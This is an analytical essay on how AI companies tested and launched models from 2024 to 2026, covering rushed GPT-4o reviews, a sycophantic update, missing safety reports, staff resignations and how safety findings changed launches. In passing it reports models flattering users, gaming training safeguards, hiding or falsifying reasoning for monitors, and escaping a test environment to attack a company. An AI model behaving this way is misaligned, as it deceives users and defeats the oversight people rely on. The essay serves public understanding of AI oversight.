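The invitation proves little by itself, since events have to be planned in advance and the staff expected GPT-4o to pass. The shortage of time is more serious. The Post reported that the tests took one week, while a source for Kahn and colleagues said nine days, with people working more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she said that the date could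 not move. OpenAI's safety teams had no written right to delay a launch, so they depended on one executive's support, and they lost it when the company was particularly keen to launch on time.

A representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account. The team had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests revealed anything alarming. The team rehearsed, lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it.

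OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held added that OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan was a good idea because OpenAI could have responded to a worrying finding by giving up some of the new version's improvements and still held its event. But it could help only with findings made before 13 May. The safety team had not entirely finished or verified its tests by the launch, though its preliminary view was that the model was safe. According to Kahn and colleagues, a researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion (its ability to change people's minds) instead of the "medium" that OpenAI had given it. Under its own rules, OpenAI could not release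 a model with a high rating.

OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. It may be right about the flaw, but outsiders cannot check. The number of users is weaker evidence because, as with Bing's ratings, people don't complain about falsehoods they believe. The timing also put the researcher in a difficult position, because a high rating after the launch would have meant withdrawing the company's main product rather than using the fallback version, as it would have before. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before a release under its framework, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

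In addition to the tests in May, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). This is consistent with the complaints, because the outsiders worked on unfinished versions, while the Preparedness team had to wait for the final model before it could start.

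### Objections to o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed to turn it into a product almost as soon as its training ended, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The company was then trying to raise up to $7 billion. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and some employees thought it was not safe enough. The company overruled them, but released only a less capable "preview" and a small version for mathematics and coding. Weeks after the release, staff were still refining the model's answers, which OpenAI normally finishes doing before a launch.

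The evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o because much of it comes from one anonymous source, and the objections mixed safety with ordinary complaints about quality. OpenAI's reply is notable because it came from two directors with a say in delaying launches. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who held two of the four seats on the Safety and Security Committee, stated that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". Their quoted remarks don't show whether they had heard the staff's objections first.

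### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had been given up to six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to a summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes someone who knew about the testing of o3, the successor to o1, as calling the new approach "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times story.

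OpenAI also drew complaints about what it tested. Someone who wants to misuse a model may be able to train it further on specialised material, such as virology papers. OpenAI had committed to testing for this by building such versions itself, which requires custom data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to the Financial Times, the company had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, included a result from such testing for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

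A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints (snapshots of a model taken before training ends) and then releasing a different version. Outside evaluators also had to test earlier checkpoints. METR received one for GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025.

OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly revised Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so closed off inside the company that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

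The six-month figure exaggerates the change because OpenAI also spent those months training GPT-4 to behave better, and its testers were working out for the first time how to examine such a capable model. By 2025 they had tests ready to run. But according to Windows Central's summary, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into the work. They would have missed those abilities if they had stopped after a week.

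The defence of testing checkpoints holds only if late changes to a model matter little. Before the end of the month, an update to GPT-4o gave OpenAI reason to doubt this.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI regularly retrains the models in ChatGPT to adjust their personality and make them more helpful. On 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, it rolled out such an update to GPT-4o, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

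OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

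The update had gone through OpenAI's normal review. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group liked it.

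Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, disliked the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified the problem as flattery. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

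By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. A fuller account on 2 May did mention them. Without it, outsiders would probably have assumed that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything before the launch.

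OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. It said it would now block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when users' reactions looked good, and would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

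If OpenAI keeps this promise, a tester no longer needs quantitative evidence to stop a launch. But the company did not say who would give the approval or whether a tester could insist on a delay. The clearest result so far is that, by GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added pre-deployment tests of how a model responds to signs of delusion or mania and whether it encourages unhealthy attachment. These tests should help catch a repeat of the April failure, but they will not help with a fault that nobody has thought to measure. To catch such a fault, OpenAI would have to act on someone's unease, which it declined to do in April.

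### Missing reports and missing reviews

In the same months, several companies released models without the usual safety report. Neither a missing report nor a long one shows how well a company tested its model, although critics often treated missing reports as a sign that the companies had not done the testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, though it called the model its most capable yet. Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page document three weeks after the launch and a longer one in late June.

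Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided not to publish results while the model was still officially a "preview". The company's statement of 2 April supports the second explanation, as does its later policy of one full report per family of models. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, records that Google DeepMind eventually reported results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for acting autonomously. But those results were published in June and don't show when Google ran the tests, so dated test records would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

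In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. This definition would stop a company from postponing its obligations by calling a release a preview, much as Google had called Bard an experiment. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. In April, the company had not answered when asked directly whether the institute was involved.

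OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said the model was "not a frontier model", since o3 and another of its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument about danger, because a weaker model is less likely to cross a threshold that a stronger one has not reached. However, Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and that nobody outside the company could tell whether it exceeded the limits that GPT-4o had stayed below. A model that is weaker overall can also be better at one dangerous task.

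xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI did not release the results at the time. As with Gemini, the public had a claim that a review existed and no means of judging it.

A late report can weaken even a review that did take place. A company that must publish on launch day has to write up its results beforehand, which lets a reviewer point to any unfinished test. If the report can follow three weeks later, the launch can go ahead before the tests are finished. Publishing at launch also exposes any disagreement between the testers' findings and the company's conclusion while it still matters. No law at the time obliged the companies to tell the public what their models could do, as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in City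 AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o1 and the April update before releasing them, but it overruled the staff who had doubts because it expected to launch unless they could give it a good enough reason not to. A fixed launch date makes this worse because staff must find that reason by the deadline, and they usually haven't if the tests are unfinished. The model can then launch without anyone having shown that it is safe.

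A short test that finds no serious problems is much weaker evidence of safety than a long one, even though both results are reported the same way in a launch meeting. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that testers would need 60 days on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. If the model has the ability, the chance that they still haven't found it after *t* days is e^(−t/60), which is 89% after a week and 5% after six months. Finding nothing in a week therefore lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 10% to only 9%, while finding nothing in six months lowers it to just over 0.5%.

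The April update shows that a company can make its reviewers justify a delay even without pressure from a rival's event. OpenAI has described no outside deadline for that release, and users already had a working version, so waiting a week to find out what the testers disliked would have done very little harm.

OpenAI's side has some merit, because reviewers can always ask for more time and an uneasy feeling about a new model is often wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and outsiders don't know how many of the harmless ones also felt off to someone. If every such feeling stopped a release, users would wait longer for improvements, including safer behaviour. A sensible rule would require stronger evidence for more disruptive delays. One experienced tester's unease might be enough to delay a routine update for a few days, while a long delay to a major launch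 would require a specific finding.

### Faster tests or weaker ones

OpenAI's explanation for the shorter tests deserves consideration, because a computer can put thousands of dangerous requests to a model overnight, which would take a human team weeks. In the invented example, testers who could search about 26 times as fast would learn as much in a week as they previously learned in six months. AI can also help with work that people would struggle to do at all. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, detected many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not hiding its abilities.

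Automation speeds up existing tests. It helps less with running trials with human participants, building specialised versions of a model, or noticing unexpected faults. In April 2025 the automated tests gave good results, but people talking to the model sensed that something was wrong. The testers who complained to the Post and the Financial Times knew how their own tools worked and still wanted more time. The better reading of these two years is that OpenAI's reviews became faster at finding familiar dangers but worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

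OpenAI could get better evidence by continuing to test some models for six months after release and publishing whatever the first week of testing had missed. If testers found nothing serious in the extra months, the company would have a strong case that the short reviews were enough. The record of delays would also help, since a review that can stop a launch should sometimes run past the planned date when a result is unclear. A more direct experiment would be to deliberately train a dangerous ability or a subtle fault into a model and see whether reviewers who don't know what to look for find it within the days they normally get.

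## Resignations, open letters and leaks as pressure on launches

The OpenAI testers who wanted more time with GPT-4o in 2024 had no right to insist on it. But staff without a veto can still resign, sign a letter or call a reporter. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyal members put off leaving while they think they can still improve things. Managers can easily ignore a complaint, but less easily if they believe the person complaining might leave over it.

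Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, even though their complaints would have been the most effective. After each resignation over safety at an AI company, the remaining staff are, on average, slightly less worried about safety.

### When a threat to resign is credible

A threat to resign can change a launch only if the person in charge hears it before the launch and believes it. It is more believable if the employee has another job to go to and would lose little money by leaving. It matters more if the employee has rare skills or if many colleagues would leave too.

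Suppose a delay would cost a company $100 million and losing a researcher would cost $10 million. One researcher threatens to resign unless the company waits, and the chief executive thinks there is an even chance that the researcher means it. The expected loss from launching is $5 million, so the launch goes ahead. If thirty researchers make the same threat, and each is equally likely to mean it, the expected loss is $150 million, so waiting is cheaper.

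Few safety teams could impose a loss like that alone. They would usually need the engineers who build and run the models to join them, and many of those engineers own shares that may gain value from a successful launch.

### The founders of Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic the following year. A threat to resign would have been credible because they had rare skills, left as a group, and could raise money for their own company, but they don't seem to have made one over any particular launch. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company and better to build your own.

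The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI did not visibly change any launch there. GPT-3 had been available to customers since June 2020 and stayed available. OpenAI also lost people who had supported the staged release of GPT-2, including Amodei and Jack Clark. By leaving to run their own company, the founders gained authority over launches, and they used it in 2022 to keep the first Claude from the public.

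### The staff letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Their worries included what Altman had told them about safety reviews, but the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model. Helen Toner testified in 2026 that the dispute began when Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided some concerns. Newsday reported that the directors described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Mira Murati was concerned that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

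Tasha McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes their statement that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter.

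This threat met every condition. The signatories made up 97% of the staff, they had some of the rarest skills in the industry, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Staying could also have cost them money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that the crisis might have stopped. Altman was back within a week, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

The most effective staff pressure in OpenAI's history was directed against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and employees had no formal power over them. Any board considering halting a launch must now take into account whether staff would accept it, especially if a halt would reduce the value of employees' shares.

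The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees wanted faster launches or trusted Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit that she had signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, within days of the GPT-4o launch. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023.

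William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, complained more directly about launches. The Sun Journal reported that he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

Leike could easily find another job, and soon joined Anthropic. If he had threatened in April to resign unless the testers got more time, OpenAI might have listened. There is no sign that he did, and he resigned only after GPT-4o was released. Sutskever had less influence because he had been absent since Altman's return. OpenAI moved the rest of their team to other parts of the company.

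The resignations may have helped prompt OpenAI's board to create the Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the authority to halt a release. The board formed it less than two weeks after Leike's post. OpenAI did not say it was responding to Leike, and it was also starting to train a new flagship model, which would have been a reason to create the committee anyway. But the company had just lost both leaders of a well-known safety team, so it had good reason to show that someone was in charge of safety.

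### Exit agreements

That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or tell anyone about the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

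In Hirschman's terms, the agreements let people exit only if they gave up their voice. They also discouraged warnings from former employees, who could otherwise speak most freely because they had no job to lose.

Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would remove the threat to their shares from its exit paperwork. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, accuses Anthropic of hiding similar clauses in severance agreements and backing down only after the criticism of OpenAI. The post draws on accounts from former employees and calls a co-founder's claim that the clauses were ambiguous "a straightforward lie".

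OpenAI's reversal on its non-disparagement agreements is the clearest success for dissent. It was also an easy concession, because the agreements were indefensible once people could read them, nobody had to judge a technical risk, and dropping them didn't delay any product.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signatories, including all those still at OpenAI, withheld their names. The group asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise risks anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies to accept open criticism and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

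These demands concerned who could speak, so meeting all of them would not have delayed any launch. Some later rules resemble them. Anthropic now lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, for instance, and California has given some AI workers legal protection. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but lawmakers had other reasons to act, and Anthropic had begun building its reporting system earlier.

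### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, and that the company's staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". The Decoder took this to mean that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles.

Sharma's resignation letter, printed in full in Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026), named no model, launch or decision. He thanked his colleagues, wrote that he had seen the same failing in himself and in society, and said he hoped to explore a poetry degree. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

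Sharma's complaint didn't mention a launch, so Anthropic couldn't change one in response. He may have been discreet, or he may have had no particular launch in mind. Two weeks after his last day, Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with two narrower ones, which made its rules less likely to cause delays.

Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI that week, gave a much more specific reason. According to CNN, she objected to the company's advertising plans because people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships in the belief that it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had already begun testing advertisements, so she too was objecting to something already under way.

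### A letter that the executives signed

Employees of several leading AI developers published a joint statement on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The statement had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,300.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and policy ways to control the speed of automated AI research across the whole field. They did not ask any company to delay a model.

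The statement's signatories did not threaten to resign. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These people already had great influence over their own companies' launches, so the statement was hardly a demand from staff to management. Its premise was that no company would slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

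This premise is reasonable, but it also gives executives an excuse. A chief executive who has signed can agree with a worried tester about the danger and say that the solution has to come from the US government.

Within weeks, OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model and paused some of its training. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's steps to pause training as partly a response to growing concern among researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost several people who had led safety work, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

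If Freedman is right, OpenAI changed a launch partly because it feared resignations, without anyone having to make a public threat. But he was an outside observer, and Axios did not report why Heidecke and the others had left. OpenAI attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to Astra's hacking ability. Those reasons might have been enough to cause the pause, though they would also have made its researchers more likely to leave.

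### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a longer period at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions".

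Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people or accounts within days, if X's view count is a reliable measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with 6.1 million views for Leike's post and about a million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mainly to timing, since many Americans had turned against data centres that year. Beliefs can also spread through repetition, whether or not they are true, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

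Coxon's financial sacrifice is better evidence, at least of his sincerity. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still owned shares in OpenAI. The public is more likely to believe a warning from someone who gave up a lot of money to make it, but the prospect of losing that money makes managers less likely to believe a threat to resign.

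Colleagues also supported Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon's resignation gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak, and they kept the access and influence he had lost by leaving.

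Still, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about what the race would lead the company to do later, so there was no particular launch for Anthropic to reconsider. OpenAI had already released Astra, and Nolan reported that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The response to Coxon was mostly political. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #81* that the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown within days of the post.

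### The report of 24 November 2026

In November the dissent shifted to unreleased models. More than two dozen sources who knew of internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told *Scoop* that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026). The models had become very hard to contain in tests. Some found ways around safeguards to score better in training, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

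Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, perhaps selling products built on them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a strong objection to internal use as a compromise, because a model that can escape its tests is also dangerous on the company's own computers.

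It is unclear how widespread the doubts were. Two dozen people are a small share of the thousands the two companies employ, and Mills's sources included people outside the companies. But the sources knew about the internal debates, and neither company denied them in its quoted reply.

Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. No other launch decision followed public dissent so closely, but six days is little time to make such a decision. Anthropic may already have been planning the pause, and the sources may have been describing the discussions that led to it. If so, the staff could have influenced the decision by arguing inside the company, and the article would have had little effect.

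### The costs of dissent

People who resign can no longer see test results or argue in meetings. Coxon could describe Anthropic as it was in early September, but he can't know what its next model does. The company also chooses their replacements, and it may choose people who are easier to work with. But a safety researcher who moves to a rival doesn't necessarily weaken safety work across the industry. Early in 2026, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, a job with more formal influence over launches than most.

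Employees who stay and object also take risks. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to CNN, OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said the firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". Neither outsiders nor most of her former colleagues can tell who is right, and those colleagues may decide to keep their own objections to themselves.

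Leaks give a partial picture, because an employee who thinks a model is safe has little reason to contact a reporter. Anonymous sources may also exaggerate, and readers can't check what information those sources had. But the people who defend a launch are also selective about what they say, and they can use the company's press office to publicize it.

The most serious harm from leaks may be that managers stop sharing test results widely for fear of seeing them in the news, so fewer people can object to a bad result before a launch. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the directors a memo about poor security. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all staff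 with regular clearance access to its full Risk Reports. Fear of leaks might explain the change, but fear of spies would explain it equally well.

### Changed rules and changed launches

Since 2020, dissent by safety staff has changed companies' rules more clearly than it has changed launches. OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements in direct response to public criticism, and it may have created its Safety and Security Committee in response to the resignations of 2024. In September 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's post, it published guidelines on safety cases for training. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for a Chinese financial news site, a colleague must write a report arguing against the safety case for each training run. Senior reviewers then consider the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,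 who had signed the July letter.

These guidelines come closer to giving safety staff a veto than anything in OpenAI's earlier frameworks. But they apply to training, and executives hold the veto. A tester can write the report arguing against a run but can't stop the run. OpenAI presented the guidelines as its current view of good practice and was still putting them into effect, so it is uncertain how much pressure from staff shaped them.

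No public evidence shows that a resignation, letter or leak by itself stopped a launch. The most likely cases are the slower release of Astra and Anthropic's pause in November, but in both the company had alarming evidence about its models as well as worried employees. Part of the reason is that staff usually can't discuss an unreleased model without breaking a confidentiality agreement, so most of them speak publicly only after its release, when the company can still change a rule but can no longer delay the launch.

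The public record probably understates the effect of private threats. If a researcher told a chief executive "wait a month or I resign", and the company waited, neither would have much reason to announce it. The public would therefore hear mostly from people who had failed to persuade their managers and left.

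## Why reviews usually change a launch instead of stopping it, 2025–2026

Staff who resigned or spoke out rarely delayed a model, but safety concerns did change five launches between February 2025 and July 2026. The concerns affected when a company released a model, who could use it, or which protections came with it, but no company cancelled a launch in these cases.

| Model | Finding | Who decided | What changed | Delay |
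|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Staff feared it could help make bioweapons; further tests did not confirm this | Anthropic's chief executive | More testing, then launch | Some days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed a weapons threshold | Anthropic, naming no individual | New filters and tighter security | None announced |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI wanted to check "high-risk areas"; the model stayed below the thresholds | OpenAI's chief executive | More testing, then launch | About three weeks |
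| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself | Anthropic, naming no individual | Selected partners only | About two months until the public got a filtered successor |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US officials had security concerns; OpenAI rated the model below its highest threshold | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Selected partners first | About two weeks |

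### A few more days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Dario Amodei received a Slack message saying that senior members of the safety team were concerned people could use the model to help make biological weapons without the right safeguards. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion. According to *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei, the company's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and ran tests from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei joined by video.

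The testers offered to go without sleep, finish in 72 hours and keep to the launch date. Amodei replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

Anthropic's testers offered to rush, but Amodei refused because he wanted them to have a proper week. Their offer suggests how much pressure a launch date puts on people even when nobody above them insists on it. An executive also controlled the schedule for GPT-4o, and in that case refused the testers' request for more time.

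Amodei supplied the quotation, and the story reflects well on him, so it deserves some caution. The delay was also a fairly easy test of his resolve because, although he called it "painful", it was short and the result let him launch. If the testers had confirmed their fears, Anthropic's framework would have let the company weaken the model or block some of its answers until stronger protections were ready, instead of withholding it.

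### Filters for Claude Opus 4

The false alarm may have helped with the next model. At the time, Anthropic's framework grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and every model so far had needed only level 2. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed well below that threshold but had improved on related tasks. After launching it, the company decided to give its next most advanced model level 3 protections whether or not tests showed it needed them, because it wanted to practise before the protections became compulsory.

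That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the weapons tests, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the framework required the stronger protections unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty was enough to require them. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts.

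The main new protection was a set of filters, which are other language models given a smaller job. They read what a user sends and what Claude writes back, and block a narrow range of answers about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the filters to tell them apart. It also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections). They found a small number, and Anthropic found ways to fix the weaknesses.

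Anthropic also introduced or strengthened more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store them. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic announced no delay, probably because it had started preparing about three months earlier. The protections included filters that needed extra computing and would sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic itself decided that the protections were good enough, though it conceded that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

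### OpenAI's downloadable model

OpenAI had a harder problem in the summer of 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight model since GPT-2. Once people could download the weights, the company couldn't add a filter or cut off someone who misused the model.

OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model by the end of June. Altman first postponed it because researchers had made unexpected progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for safety tests and said he did not know how long they would take. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research leader, said, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that the company could not withdraw the model after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes both men. The delay had a commercial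 cost because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek led in open models, as Phillips pointed out in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*.

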